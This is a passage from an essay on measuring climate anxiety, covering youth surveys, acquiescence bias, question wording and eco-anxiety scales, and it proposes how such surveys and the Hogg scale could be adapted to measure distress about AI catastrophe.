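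The numbers are more manageable if people count only their own death. The colleague who puts the risk at 1% is like a patient facing an operation with a 1% death rate, who might reasonably be nervous for a week and still book a summer holiday. But this leaves out the deaths of her children and everyone else, which are a large part of what people fear about AI.

Multiplying probability by badness also doesn't determine how long the fear should last. The philosopher Oded Na'aman argues that grief can fittingly fade although the loss stays the same. Perhaps fear of AI should also fade while the estimated risk stays the same. Fritz doubts that anxiety generally works like this, since a person waiting for news of an operation may fittingly be most anxious just before the news arrives. He also considers a threshold of combined badness and probability above which a lack of anxiety would be a mistake.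 Defenders of the threshold would have to explain why it lies where it does, and he doesn't offer an explanation.

Claims about which risk merits more fear are easier to defend than claims about how much fear a risk merits. Other things being equal, a 50% chance merits more fear than a 1% chance. The colleague at 50% fears too little for what she believes if she feels only the twinge that Fritz feels when his niece looks likely to stub her toe, and the colleague at 1% grieves too much if he mourns as though the end were certain. Fear can also fit an estimate that the evidence doesn't support, as it may for someone who arrived at 50% after one alarming video.

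A fear that fits the danger may still be more than a person should put up with. Fritz argues that feeling all the anxiety that fits would be against almost anyone's interests, because possible bad outcomes are everywhere and anxiety seldom helps to prevent them. The colleague whose estimate is 50% could therefore have good reason to want less fear than that estimate merits, and a therapist could help her reduce it without disputing the estimate.

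## Large youth surveys and the dispute over their questions

The best-known figures on how common climate anxiety is come from two surveys of people aged 16 to 25, one in ten countries and one in the United States. In both, most respondents were worried about climate change, and a large minority thought their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. Researchers who ask about specific symptoms find far fewer people in difficulty, and the difference in questions probably explains much of the gap.

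### Ten countries in 2021

*Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 10,000 people, 1,000 each in Australia, Brazil, Finland, France, India, Nigeria, the Philippines, Portugal, Britain and the United States. Caroline Hickman is the psychotherapist who calls eco-anxiety a sign of mental health, and Pihkala was one of her co-authors. The polling company Kantar recruited respondents from online panels, whose members take surveys in return for points. Kantar set quotas for age, gender and region, and the researchers weighted the answers to correct remaining imbalances. The campaign group Avaaz paid for the survey.

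The invitation gave the survey's length but not its topic, so that it wouldn't mainly attract people who already cared about the climate. People could still leave once they saw the questions. Of the 15,543 who started, 10,000 finished, which is 64% (the paper gives 68%). Even if everyone who dropped out was unworried, a majority of starters (54%) would have been at least moderately worried, compared with the reported 84% of finishers.

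Among those who finished the survey, 59% were very or extremely worried, and more than 45% said their feelings about climate change negatively affected their daily lives. More than half reported each of seven emotions: fear, sadness, anxiety, anger, powerlessness, helplessness and guilt. Only 31% felt optimistic. Climate change made 75.5% think "the future is frightening" and 55.7% think "humanity is doomed", by their own account. The share who thought humanity was doomed ranged from 42% in Nigeria to 74% in India. The survey also asked about hesitation to have children and feelings of betrayal by governments.

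These averages don't represent the world's young people, because they give Finland as much weight as India. Hickman and colleagues think the global figures are probably higher, since young people in populous countries such as India reported more distress. India has more people than the other nine countries combined, so weighting by population would raise the average. But the result would depend mostly on 1,000 Indians who had internet access and had joined a survey panel.

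### The United States in 2023

Four of the same researchers worked on a larger American survey. Lewandowski, Clayton and colleagues (2024), in *Climate emotions, thoughts, and plans among US adolescents and young adults*, analysed answers from 15,793 people in all fifty states and Washington, DC. The Avaaz Foundation paid for this survey too. The researchers again kept the topic out of the invitation, and this time only 14% of those who started dropped out. They aimed for 400 respondents in each state and, where that was impossible, combined states such as Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont.

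They also improved the questions, most of which now offered a scale of answers, for example from "not at all" to "extremely". The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check, gave the same answer to every item in a list or contradicted themselves.

Worry was still very common, with 85% of respondents at least moderately worried about climate change and 58% very or extremely worried. Thirty-eight percent said that their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives at least moderately. In every state or group of states, more than three quarters were at least moderately worried.

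Responses differed by political party, though less than might be expected. Among respondents aged 18 to 25, 93% of Democrats, 87% of independents and others, and 74% of Republicans were at least moderately worried. The figures for "humanity is doomed" were 72%, 66% and 51%. People who reported more kinds of severe weather in their area were also more distressed, to about the same extent in each political group. The weather may have distressed them, but people who already worry about the climate may also be quicker to remember a hot July as a heatwave.

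Among American respondents, the share who were at least moderately worried rose from 75% in 2021 to 85% in 2023, and the share reporting an effect on daily life rose from 26% to 38%. Lewandowski and colleagues advise caution in concluding that distress increased, because the panels, the weighting and the answer scales all changed between the two surveys. Someone who would answer no to a yes/no question about daily life might well choose "moderately" on a scale.

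People who quote the figures also tend to drop the qualifications. *Hope and Fear*, a survey of older adolescents in Northern California, reports the American result as 85% who "were worried", omitting "at least moderately".

### What a "yes" can mean

*Poll Questions*, by Hickman, Marks and colleagues, gives the exact wording of the 2021 survey. The question about worry had five levels, but the questions about emotions, thoughts and daily life offered only "yes", "no" and "prefer not to say". The researchers wanted to know whether feelings were present, not how strong they were, and thought some respondents would be unfamiliar with rating scales. They accept that the answers can't show severity. A "yes" to "anxious" could come from Caroline Wiese, whose panic lasted for days, or from someone who feels a little uneasy during the weather forecast.

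The question about daily life has the same problem, but worse. Respondents gave a single answer about whether their feelings negatively affected "at least one" of nine things, including sleep, school, relationships, having fun and spending time in nature. The question set no time period or minimum amount. Inés, the nursing student who sleeps well and passes her exams, could truthfully say yes because news of a drought once spoiled her evening. A student who has dropped out of university because of climate panic would also say yes. The 45% therefore includes people with functional impairment but doesn't show how many there are.

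The question about thoughts began, "Does climate change make you think any of the following?" A respondent who answered yes to "humanity is doomed" might expect human extinction, have the thought on bad days, or just consider the situation very serious. Someone who is certain that nuclear war will kill everyone should, strictly speaking, answer no, because climate change isn't what makes her think so. In the American version, respondents rated how much climate change made them think each thing. For "humanity is doomed", 63% chose at least "moderately", though it is hard to know what thinking this moderately would involve.

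Far fewer people agree when the question is more literal. In December 2025, 25% of American adults considered it likely that climate change would cause human extinction, according to YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful to the world than to them personally*. Only 9% thought it was already too late to avoid the worst effects. Younger adults in the poll reported more climate distress than older ones, so age may explain part of the difference from the youth surveys. But the difference is large enough to suggest that many young people who say humanity is doomed aren't predicting extinction.

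Neither youth survey asked the same questions about another threat. If 70% of the same young people also said that the cost of housing makes the future frightening, the 75.5% figure for climate change would look more like general pessimism, whereas 20% for housing would suggest a fear specific to climate change. Lewandowski and colleagues cite other polls in which young Americans rank climate change among their main concerns, alongside gun violence and the economy. Those polls show that climate change matters to young people, but they don't measure how much more it frightens them than the other issues do.

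Avaaz's funding is a fair reason to look closely at these surveys, since a group that campaigns on climate change has an interest in alarming results. In 2021 Avaaz arranged for Kantar to collect the data but had no part in analysing the answers or writing the paper, and in 2023 the funder had no part in the design either. The researchers also had strong views, and their 2021 paper describes them as "disturbed" by the results and calls on governments to act. None of this makes the percentages wrong. The questions are a better test of the surveys than the funding is, because anyone can read them and judge whether they lead the respondent.

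### Automatic yes answers

Some people answer yes whatever the question, perhaps because they are in a hurry or want to be agreeable. Psychologists call this acquiescence. It matters for the 2021 survey because 12 of the 14 emotions listed were unpleasant and all seven thoughts were negative, so almost every automatic yes counted as distress.

Hickman and colleagues acknowledge that yes/no questions can exaggerate acquiescence, but argue that a third option can reduce it. This reply is weak because their third option, "prefer not to say", is a way to refuse a question rather than a middle answer, and fewer than 4% chose it for any of the emotions or thoughts. They also point out that respondents said yes to negative statements more often than to positive or neutral ones, which is a better reply. Someone who says yes to everything will say yes to "optimistic" as well as "afraid", but 67% said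 they were afraid and only 31% said they were optimistic. Automatic answers can't explain that difference, though they may have raised both figures.

The word "indifferent" offers a rough way to estimate by how much. 29% of respondents said that climate change made them feel indifferent, which is odd in a sample where most people were afraid and sad. Suppose that:

- all of them were saying yes automatically, and so also said yes to "humanity is doomed";
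- everyone else answered both questions sincerely;
- the automatic yes-sayers really believe that humanity is doomed as often as everyone else does.

Out of every 100 respondents, 29 then gave answers that carry no information. Among the other 71, the number who said that humanity is doomed is 55.7 − 29 = 26.7. The share who believe it is

(55.7 − 29) / (100 − 29) = 26.7 / 71 ≈ 38%.

The 38% figure is a rough lower estimate because the first assumption is harsh. Some people really are indifferent, and others may feel indifferent one week and frightened the next. If there were fewer yes-sayers, the true share must be higher. For example, about 16% of respondents were not even moderately worried. If all of them were sincerely indifferent, 13% would be yes-sayers, and the share who believe humanity is doomed would rise to 49%. But 38% isn't a strict minimum, since someone can carelessly say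 yes to most questions and still say no to "indifferent".

The same calculation changes the order of the countries:

| Country | "Humanity is doomed" | "Indifferent" | Doomed, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 67.3% | 20.7% | 59% |
| Portugal | 61.6% | 15.0% | 55% |
| India | 74.0% | 46.3% | 52% |
| Philippines | 73.3% | 48.1% | 49% |
| France | 48.0% | 18.1% | 37% |
| Britain | 51.0% | 25.9% | 34% |
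| Australia | 50.4% | 29.5% | 30% |
| United States | 45.7% | 26.1% | 27% |
| Finland | 43.1% | 30.0% | 19% |
| Nigeria | 42.2% | 30.5% | 17% |

India and the Philippines have the highest figures for doom, but also for indifference, and both are near the top for optimism, as we would expect if more people there said yes to every question. The adjusted figures are too crude to rank countries that are close together, but they make it doubtful that young Indians are more pessimistic than young Brazilians.

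Another result in the 2021 paper suggests the same thing. People who reported an effect on daily life were somewhat more worried, with a correlation of 0.22 (0 means no association and 1 a perfect one), but they also felt more reassured by what governments were doing, with a correlation of 0.21. It is strange that reassurance correlates with impairment almost as strongly as worry does. Careless agreement could produce this pattern, but so could differences between countries, since Indian respondents reported more impairment than most and felt the most reassured.

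The American survey included a statement that helps check for acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Even after the researchers had removed inattentive people, 18% of respondents agreed at least moderately that climate change would make their lives better. A few may have sincerely expected to benefit, for example from milder winters. If they were all acquiescent, the 63% for "humanity is doomed" would fall to 55%, and if everyone who chose "indifferent" was acquiescent, it would fall to 42%. The share who expected a better life was nearly the same among Democrats and Republicans, so acquiescence probably doesn't explain the gap between the parties.

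### One changed word

Small changes in wording can also shift answers when people read carefully. Understanding Society, a long-running study of British households, asks people to rate from one to five their agreement that the effects of climate change are "too far in the future to worry me". Lieke Voorintholt and her colleagues randomly assigned respondents to see either this statement or a version ending in "worry about". About 33% expressed the highest level of concern with the original wording, compared with about 40% with the alternative, according to the University of Groningen's *How does wording influence concerns about climate change?* (2026).

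*Measuring worries about climate change* (2026) argues that the two wordings get different answers because "worry me" makes people think about how climate change will harm them personally, while "worry about" also makes them think about harm to society. The oldest respondents accounted for most of the difference. An eighty-year-old may not expect to live through the worst of climate change but still think it is serious for everyone else.

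The wording must have caused the difference, but we can't subtract seven points from the youth surveys' results, because those surveys used different questions and their respondents were at the age where the change in wording should matter least.

Two American poll results from November 2024 also differ by seven points. Verasight's *Half of Americans rarely or never feel stressed about climate change* reports that 46% of adults felt "nervous, depressed, or emotionally stressed" about the future at least sometimes because of climate change. Verasight's *Climate-related events stress out about half of Americans* reports 53% when the question named heat waves, wildfires and floods. This is weaker evidence about wording, because a wildfire is a different source of stress as well as an easier one to picture. Still, a reader who saw only the two titles would get opposite impressions of how stressed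 Americans are.

### Clinical screens find fewer people

The Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University jointly run regular surveys of American adults. In December 2022 they adapted two questionnaires that doctors use to decide who needs a fuller assessment, the GAD-2 for anxiety and the PHQ-2 for depression, which have two questions each. Respondents said how often in the past two weeks they had experienced each symptom "because of global warming".

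*Global Warming, Emotional Responses, and Mental Health* (2023), by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, reports that few respondents had symptoms of anxiety or depression. On at least several days, 11% had felt nervous, anxious or on edge, 9% had been unable to stop or control their worrying, 9% had felt down or hopeless, and 7% had lost interest in doing things. "Several days" is the mildest answer above "not at all", so the share who would need a fuller assessment must be smaller.

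We can't compare this 11% directly with the 45% or 38% from the youth surveys, because young people may generally be more distressed than adults. Comparing answers within the same survey is safer. Of these adults, 64% were at least somewhat worried about global warming, 32% said they felt very or moderately anxious when they thought about it, and 11% had recently had symptoms of anxiety because of it. Age can't explain this drop, since the same people answered all three questions.

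The symptom figures may have risen since. By May 2025, 39% felt anxious, according to *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2025). Worry itself has hardly changed. In April 2026, 66% were at least somewhat worried (Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues, 2026).

People can also report a strong emotion about something they rarely think about. Leiserowitz and colleagues report that in November 2025, 45% of American adults said they felt at least moderately afraid when thinking about global warming, but only 38% thought about it a few times a month or more. At least 7% of adults therefore reported fear of something they think about a few times a year at most. Their answers may be sincere, but they describe how people feel when a pollster raises the subject, not how much it occupies them from day to day.

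The table puts the main American figures on distress side by side. The youth surveys supplied the first two rows, and YouGov the last.

| Date | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Aged 16 to 25 | Feelings about climate change harm daily life (yes or no) | 26% |
| 2023 | Aged 16 to 25 | The same, at least "moderately" | 38% |
| December 2022 | Adults | Very or moderately anxious when thinking about it | 32% |
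| December 2022 | Adults | Nervous, anxious or on edge because of it on several of the last 14 days | 11% |
| November 2024 | Adults | Nervous, depressed or stressed because of it at least sometimes | 46% |
| December 2025 | Adults | Distress such as anxiety or grief because of it | 23% |

Clinical screens have their own weakness because they rely on people knowing why they feel bad. Someone who sleeps poorly may blame the climate when the real cause is her job, or the other way round. One way to deal with this is to ask about each symptom twice. In *Climate Change Related Depression, Anxiety and Stress Symptoms Perceived by Medical Students*, students first answered each item in its usual form and then again about climate change.

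Another study used paired questionnaires of this kind with people who already had psychiatric diagnoses. *The relationship of climate change awareness and psychopathology in persons with pre-existing mental health diagnoses* reports that only 10% of them had no significant symptoms on the ordinary anxiety questionnaire, while 76% had none on the climate version. Most of these patients were anxious but did not attribute it to the climate. Researchers using only the climate version would have missed how anxious the patients were, and a careless reader might have blamed climate change for all of the anxiety if only the ordinary version had been used.

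### How to ask about AI catastrophe

"Does AI make you think that humanity is doomed?" would be an easy question to put in a survey, and it would have every fault of the climate version. A better survey would keep apart what people expect, how often they think about it, how they feel and what it does to their lives. The questions might run like this:

1. In the last two weeks, on how many days were you unable to stop or control worrying about anything at all?
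2. How likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that AI will kill all or nearly all humans in the next thirty years? How likely is it that nuclear war will? That climate change will?
3. On how many of the last 14 days did you think about the possibility that AI will do this?
4. When you thought about it, how afraid, angry, sad, calm, hopeful or indifferent did you feel, from "not at all" to "extremely"?
5. On how many of those days did it keep you awake? On how many did it stop you from working or studying? On how many did it make you avoid other people?

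The general question about worry comes first so that AI isn't already on the respondent's mind. The three threats in the second question should appear in random order, and the survey should repeat the later questions for at least one of the other threats. It could also include questions about a future in which people survive but permanently lose control to AI, because some people fear that more than extinction.

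Marek, the illustration student who doesn't expect to live to forty, might put the chance of extinction at 70%, think about it on ten days and lose sleep over it on one. A classmate might put the chance at 2% but lose sleep on nine. If a pollster asked whether AI made them anxious, both would say yes. The longer survey would show that Marek is much more pessimistic but his classmate is more likely to need help.

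Researchers can measure acquiescence directly if they plan for it. Suppose they show a random half of respondents the statement "AI will probably end humanity" and the other half "Humanity will probably survive AI". If 60% of the first half and 55% of the second agree, the total is 115%. The statements contradict each other, so at least 15% of people would agree with whichever one they saw. It would then be a mistake to report that 60% expect the end of humanity.

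The British experiment also applies directly to survey questions about AI. A woman of seventy who thinks that AI might kill everyone in 2055 may not worry about it for herself, but may worry a great deal for her granddaughter. If she is asked "Does it worry you?", she has to guess which kind of worry the researcher means. It would be better to ask her separately about worry for herself, her family and people in general.

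Leaving the topic out of the invitation is as sensible for surveys about AI as for surveys about climate change, and researchers should also report how many people quit when the topic appears. An online panel may still miss some of the people researchers most want to reach, because people who are frightened of AI might avoid spending time online.

AI companies have an interest in low figures for distress, and groups campaigning to stop AI development have an interest in high ones. Whoever funds a survey, the researchers could publish the questions before collecting answers and say in advance which result they will treat as the main one. They could also show the draft to someone who thinks the danger from AI is exaggerated and someone who thinks it is imminent, and rewrite any question that either considers loaded.

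## Questionnaires that measure eco-anxiety, and adapting them to AI

Pollsters can ask about worry in a single question, but psychologists who want to know how badly someone is doing usually use a scale, a questionnaire that combines the answers to ten or twenty questions into a score. Most people tell pollsters that they are worried about climate change, yet average scores on the two main scales for climate distress are close to the minimum. One of these scales would be fairly easy to reword for AI catastrophe, but some of its questions would no longer make sense.

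### What validation means

Anyone can write a dozen questions and call the total an anxiety score. Researchers validate a scale by testing it in several ways.

Researchers usually begin with the factor structure, the way the questions fall into groups. If four questions measure fear, people who score high on one should tend to score high on the other three, but less reliably on a question about sleep. Researchers look for such groups in one sample and check whether they reappear in another. They often measure how well a proposed grouping matches the answers with the comparative fit index, which has a maximum of 1. By convention, 0.90 is acceptable and 0.95 is excellent.

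A scale should also be reliable. One kind of reliability is internal consistency, which is how closely people's answers to a group of questions agree. It is often measured with Cronbach's alpha, and researchers usually want a value of at least 0.70. A very high value can mean that the questions repeat one another. *Climate change knowledge is associated with greater worry but less anxiety* reports 0.98 for four questions about worry, but two of them are "How worried are you personally about climate change?" and "To what extent does climate change worry you?" Test-retest reliability is the other kind, and it shows whether people get similar scores when they answer again some weeks later.

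Next, researchers compare the scale with other measures. Scores should correlate strongly with other measures of climate anxiety, and less strongly with measures of general anxiety or depression. If they correlate just as strongly with general anxiety, the scale may only be measuring general anxiety.

Scores from different groups are comparable only if the groups use the scale in the same way, which psychologists call measurement invariance. Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025), in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, explain that testing for it involves several levels. The questions must cluster in the same way in every group, and each question must be as closely tied to the underlying feeling in one group as in another. Comparing averages also requires that people with the same level of that feeling give the same answers, whichever group they belong to. Suppose Finns hesitate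 to choose "nearly every day" and Brazilians don't. Brazilians will then score higher than equally frightened Finns, and Brazil will look like the more anxious country.

A scale for use in clinics needs a cut-off, a score above which someone probably needs a fuller assessment. The best way to set one is to have clinicians interview a sample of respondents without knowing their scores, then find the score that best separates people who need help from people who don't.

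### The Climate Change Anxiety Scale

Susan Clayton, who also worked on both youth surveys, published the Climate Change Anxiety Scale with Bryan Karazsia in 2020. It has 22 items, but nine concern people's experience of climate change and habits such as recycling, so most researchers use only the other 13. Respondents rate each item from 1 ("never") to 5 ("almost always").

Eight of the 13 items concern thoughts and emotions, such as "Thinking about climate change makes it difficult for me to concentrate". *Pro-Environmental Behavior and Climate Change Anxiety, Perception, Hope, and Despair* quotes another, "I have nightmares about climate change". The other five concern functional impairment. *How Can Climate Change Anxiety Induce Both Pro-Environmental Behaviours and Eco-Paralysis?* includes two of these, "My friends say I think about climate change too much" and one about finding it hard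 to have fun with family or friends.

Average scores are low. In *Climate change anxiety and pro-environmental behaviours* (Pinho, 2025), a nationally representative sample of 3,300 Portuguese adults averaged between 1.7 and 1.9 on the scale, so the typical answer was "never" or one step above it.

One criticism is that the scale measures impairment rather than anxiety. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement of Eco-Anxiety in the Chinese Context*, object that the items on thoughts and emotions don't cover fear, anxiety or worry. But Samarawickrama, Richmond and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing eco-anxiety across the lifespan*, a review of 12 scales, list it among those that do. The items quoted above support Wang and colleagues. Someone who was afraid every day but could concentrate, sleep and see friends as usual could score close to the minimum. The scale's name is therefore misleading,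 though a measure of impairment is useful in itself.

The scale does have some connection with felt anxiety. *Climate change anxiety in the scientific community* reports that, among Chilean climate researchers, scores correlated at 0.66 with self-rated climate anxiety and at 0.47 with general anxiety. A climate anxiety scale should correlate more strongly with climate anxiety, as this one does, but 0.47 is high enough to suggest that part of the score reflects a general tendency to be anxious.

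Its factor structure is less well supported. In their review, Samarawickrama and colleagues found that researchers had used the scale in 37 countries, but several independent teams could not fully reproduce its two groups of items. The reviewers rated the evidence for it as moderate. They also counted the yes/no questions from the ten-country youth survey as a scale, and noted that the survey paper reported no tests of the questions' reliability or structure.

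### The Hogg Eco-Anxiety Scale

Samarawickrama and colleagues recommend the Hogg Eco-Anxiety Scale for adults. Hogg and colleagues published it in 2021, and it covers environmental problems in general as well as climate change. Respondents say how often in the past two weeks each of 13 problems has bothered them when they thought about the environment, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). The items form four subscales:

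- affective symptoms, such as feeling afraid or worrying too much (four items);
- rumination, such as being unable to stop thinking about losses to the environment (three items);
- behavioural symptoms, which are difficulty sleeping, working or studying, and enjoying time with family and friends (three items);
- anxiety about personal impact, such as anxiety about what one's own behaviour does to the earth (three items).

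Unlike the Climate Change Anxiety Scale, it asks directly about fear and keeps fear apart from impairment.

Larionow, Mackiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Eco-Anxiety with the Polish Version of the 13-Item Hogg Eco-Anxiety Scale*, tested the translation on 634 adults. A model with four groups of items fitted the data well, with a fit index of 0.96. When the researchers treated all 13 items as one group, the index fell to 0.56, so they advise against combining them into a single eco-anxiety score. However, *Psychometric properties of the German Hogg Eco-Anxiety scale* describes a French study in which a single score seemed to work.

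The first two Hogg items, on feeling nervous and on being unable to control worrying, have the same wording as the GAD-2, the two-question screen for general anxiety. Larionow and colleagues therefore tested whether the scale was just measuring general anxiety. Their respondents answered the Hogg items and four general questions about anxiety and depression, two of which were the GAD-2 items. The general questions formed a separate group, so people evidently noticed whether a question was about the environment or about life as a whole.

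The behavioural subscale is more doubtful. Scores on the other three subscales rose with environmental concern, as they should, but scores on this one did not. It may partly measure poor sleep and trouble at work that have other causes. The general questions could not rule this out because none of them was about sleep.

Retest reliability was mixed. When 95 students answered twice, two weeks apart, agreement was 0.72 for affective symptoms but only 0.49 for behavioural symptoms, where anything below 0.50 counts as poor. Agreement for the original English version ranged from 0.38 to 0.59 over twelve weeks. Some of the change may be real, because the questions cover only the last two weeks and a student might sleep badly during a heatwave and well after it.

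Besides translating the scale, Wang and colleagues interviewed 17 Chinese adults and expanded it to 25 items, adding some on anger and on physical symptoms such as headaches and tinnitus. They then tested the items on 297 people and dropped five that did not belong clearly to one group of items, including all three on personal impact. They attribute this to China's collectivist culture, in which, they say, people think one person's behaviour matters little. But anxiety about being unable to help solve environmental problems came up 54 times in their own interviews, while tinnitus, which stayed in the scale, came up twice. The personal-impact items overlapped statistically with other groups, which does not show that this anxiety was absent.

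Scores were again very low. In Poland the subscale averages ranged from 0.34 to 0.47 on the 0-to-3 scale, and the Chinese version averaged 0.41 in a sample of 305. We would expect higher scores from these groups. The Polish respondents answered an invitation on Facebook or Instagram, half of them were 22 or younger, and four fifths were women.

The 305 Chinese respondents also completed the Climate Change Anxiety Scale, and the two scores correlated at 0.37. Wang and colleagues treat this as support for their version. The correlation seems weak for two questionnaires that are supposed to measure nearly the same thing, and researchers might reach different conclusions depending on which one they use.

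### Why polls and scales disagree

Inés, the nursing student who gives a survey company its top answer, "extremely" worried, might score near the bottom of both scales, and all three results would be correct. On the Climate Change Anxiety Scale, she might choose one step above "never" for two items and "never" for the other eleven, for a total of 15 out of 65. On the Hogg scale, she might report feeling nervous and feeling afraid on several days, and no other affective symptoms. That would give her 0.5 on the affective subscale, almost exactly the Polish average.

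The poll measures how serious she thinks the problem is, while the scales measure how often it has recently caused her trouble. *Climate change knowledge is associated with greater worry but less anxiety* found that worry and the two parts of the Climate Change Anxiety Scale formed three separate groups. It also found that people who knew more about climate change worried more but scored lower on the anxiety scale. This is a further reason to keep worry and anxiety apart, because if the two measures captured the same thing, knowledge should be related to both in the same direction.

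Unlike the poll, the scales would show a change if Inés got worse, but her scores are almost the same as those of a classmate who never thinks about the climate. A treatment trial that recruited people like Inés could hardly detect improvement, since their scores have almost no room to fall.

### Cut-offs without clinicians

Researchers use cut-offs for both scales, but little evidence supports them. *Mental health after compounding natural hazard exposure in New South Wales* treats a total of 21 or more on the Climate Change Anxiety Scale as a sign of mild to moderate distress, and *Climate change anxiety among psychiatric outpatients* uses the same cut-off. The lowest possible total is 13, so a person can reach 21 by answering one step above "never" to eight items and "never" to the other five. Pinho's averages correspond to totals between 22 and 24. It seems much more likely that the cut-off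 is too low than that the average Portuguese adult is distressed about the climate.

Larionow and colleagues propose adding up the first two items of the Hogg scale and treating a total of 3 or more as clinically significant. In their sample, 12.6% met this cutoff. They took it from the GAD-2, where it indicates a possible anxiety disorder, and did not check it against clinical interviews. It may not mean the same thing when people answer only about the environment. *Normative data and comprehensive psychometric evaluation of the Hogg Eco-Anxiety Scale* provides norms from a large Italian sample, which show how unusual a score is among Italians, though an unusual score is not necessarily a reason for treatment.

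Even the scoring varies. *Climate-Related Distress*, a Portuguese study, scored answers from 0 to 4 instead of 0 to 3, so a cut-off from Poland would not apply to its scores without conversion.

### What AI anxiety scales ask

The 21-item Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale by Wang and Wang is a common measure of AI anxiety. According to *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism*, its four parts cover learning to use AI (eight items), losing jobs to it (six), the risks of how society uses it (four) and human-like machines (three). *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* gives examples such as "Learning to use AI techniques/products makes me anxious" and "I find humanoid AI techniques/products scary". The items on societal risks may capture some fear that AI will get out of control, but none of the parts is about human extinction.

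Researchers often narrow the scale further. Sivenas (2025), in *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education*, gave 109 Greek sixteen-year-olds only the items on learning and jobs, as the most relevant to school pupils. *The Relationship Between Career Adaptability and Work Engagement Among Young Chinese Workers* kept five items from the same two parts. One is about the worry that AI "might replace humans". People who expect extinction would agree with it, and so would people who only fear losing their jobs.

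Cipriani and colleagues developed a newer scale by having a language model answer draft questions as if it were some 300 different Britons. They grouped the questions by the model's answers, then tested the groups on 301 real people. The final scale has 13 items on competence, jobs, the stress of adapting, privacy and the possibility that AI will become conscious. Two of the four measures of fit narrowly missed the researchers' thresholds. The simulated scores also had a different spread from the real ones, so the method may help with drafting a scale but can't measure how anxious people are.

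A few studies come closer to measuring distress about catastrophe. *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* reports that 96% of its 300 participants feared death, and connects this with rapid advances in AI. But its first item, "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety", does not mention AI, so a person could agree with it because of a heart condition.

*Suspicious of AI?* is a better model. It adds "because of AI" to the items of an existing scale of existential threat, three about harm to oneself and three about harm to society. One reads "because of AI, I worry that something bad is going to happen to society". This ties the fear to AI, but "something bad" could still mean mass unemployment rather than catastrophe.

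Surveys that ask for a P(doom), a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse, do ask about catastrophe explicitly. But they measure what people expect, not how they feel about it, although PsyPost's headline *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse according to new research* describes this expectation as fear. There appears to be no validated scale for distress about AI catastrophe.

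### Rewording the Hogg scale for AI

The Hogg scale is the better starting point because most of its items describe symptoms without naming their subject, which appears in the opening instruction. A version for AI might begin: "Over the last two weeks, how often have the following problems bothered you when you thought about the possibility that advanced AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity?" The instruction has to name the catastrophe because otherwise worry about losing jobs to AI would also raise the score.

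| Subscale | Hogg item | Version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Affective symptoms | Feeling afraid | Unchanged |
| Rumination | Unable to stop thinking about losses to the environment | Unable to stop thinking about what an AI catastrophe would destroy |
| Behavioural symptoms | Difficulty sleeping | Unchanged |
| Personal impact | Feeling anxious about the impact of your personal behaviours on the earth | No clear counterpart |

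The affective items need no changes, but the rumination items have to be reworded because they mention the environment. "Future climate change" can become a future AI catastrophe, and "past events related to climate change" can become past incidents with AI, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The item about losses is harder to adapt because the catastrophe has not destroyed anything yet, so the new item has to refer to losses that people imagine.

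The behavioural items can stay as they are, but some people may report "difficulty working and/or studying" because they fear for their careers rather than because they fear a catastrophe. Marek, the illustration student, fears both for the value of his skill and for his life, and he may not know which fear is making it hard for him to work.

The three items on anxiety about personal impact do not work as a single scale when adapted to AI. In the environmental version they belong together because all three concern the same behaviour. A man who drives to work may be anxious about the harm his driving does, his responsibility to drive less, and how little difference it would make if he did. In the AI version they no longer belong together, because people's contributions to the danger are so uneven. An engineer who trains the most advanced models may be anxious about her own part in the danger,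 while a retired bus driver may be anxious only that nothing he does will help. If he scores high on the third item and zero on the first, and she does the reverse, an average of the three will not describe either of them accurately.

It would be better to drop the subscale and keep the other ten items than to replace it with Cipriani and colleagues' draft scale of shame, guilt and impostor syndrome about using AI tools. A student can feel like a fraud because a chatbot wrote her essay without worrying that she has helped to end the world. Researchers could add separate questions about powerlessness for everyone, and about personal contribution for people who work at AI companies.

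### Tests for the new version

The Hogg scale's record would not transfer to the AI version, because validation applies to particular wording and particular people. The new version would have to pass at least these tests:

1. **Comprehension.** Researchers should ask a few dozen people to say aloud what they are thinking of as they answer. If many of them mention jobs or deepfakes, the opening instruction has failed.
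2. **Factor structure.** The ten items should fall into three groups in one sample and again in a second one.
3. **Reliability.** Each subscale should be internally consistent, and scores should be fairly stable over two weeks without major AI news. A second pair of measurements before and after a widely reported incident would show whether the scale responds to events.
4. **Separation from other distress.** The same people should also complete a general anxiety questionnaire, the original Hogg scale and the job items from an AI anxiety scale. If the AI and climate scores are almost identical, the scale is probably measuring a tendency to dread the future, whatever the threat.
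5. **Agreement with daily life.** People with high behavioural scores should record more bad nights in a sleep diary, and on those nights they should have been thinking about AI catastrophe.
6. **Equivalence across groups.** The scale should work in the same way for young and old, in different countries, and for AI researchers as well as the public. A researcher who thinks about catastrophic risk all day as part of her job might say that she is "unable to stop thinking" about it without being distressed.
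7. **A cut-off.** Clinicians should interview people with high, middling and low scores before anyone publishes a percentage who need help.

Low scores would make most of these tests harder. Cipriani and colleagues cite a common guideline of at least 300 participants for finding which items in a new scale group together. If only one adult in ten has had any of the ten symptoms because of AI catastrophe in the past two weeks, a general sample of 300 would contain about 30 people with symptoms, too few to show how the symptoms group together. To find 300 people with symptoms, researchers would have to survey about 3,000 adults or recruit some participants where distressed people are easier to find, such as therapists' practices and online forums about AI risk. These recruits could help test the scale, but researchers should leave them out of any estimate of how common the distress is.

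## Cross-sectional studies: anxiety, mental health and action

Once researchers have a scale, the cheapest study they can run is to give it to a few hundred people, along with questions about depression or protest, and see which answers go together. Most research on climate anxiety takes this form. It shows fairly well that people with more climate anxiety tend to have somewhat worse mental health and to do somewhat more about the climate, but the reasons are much harder to establish.

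### The link with depression and anxiety

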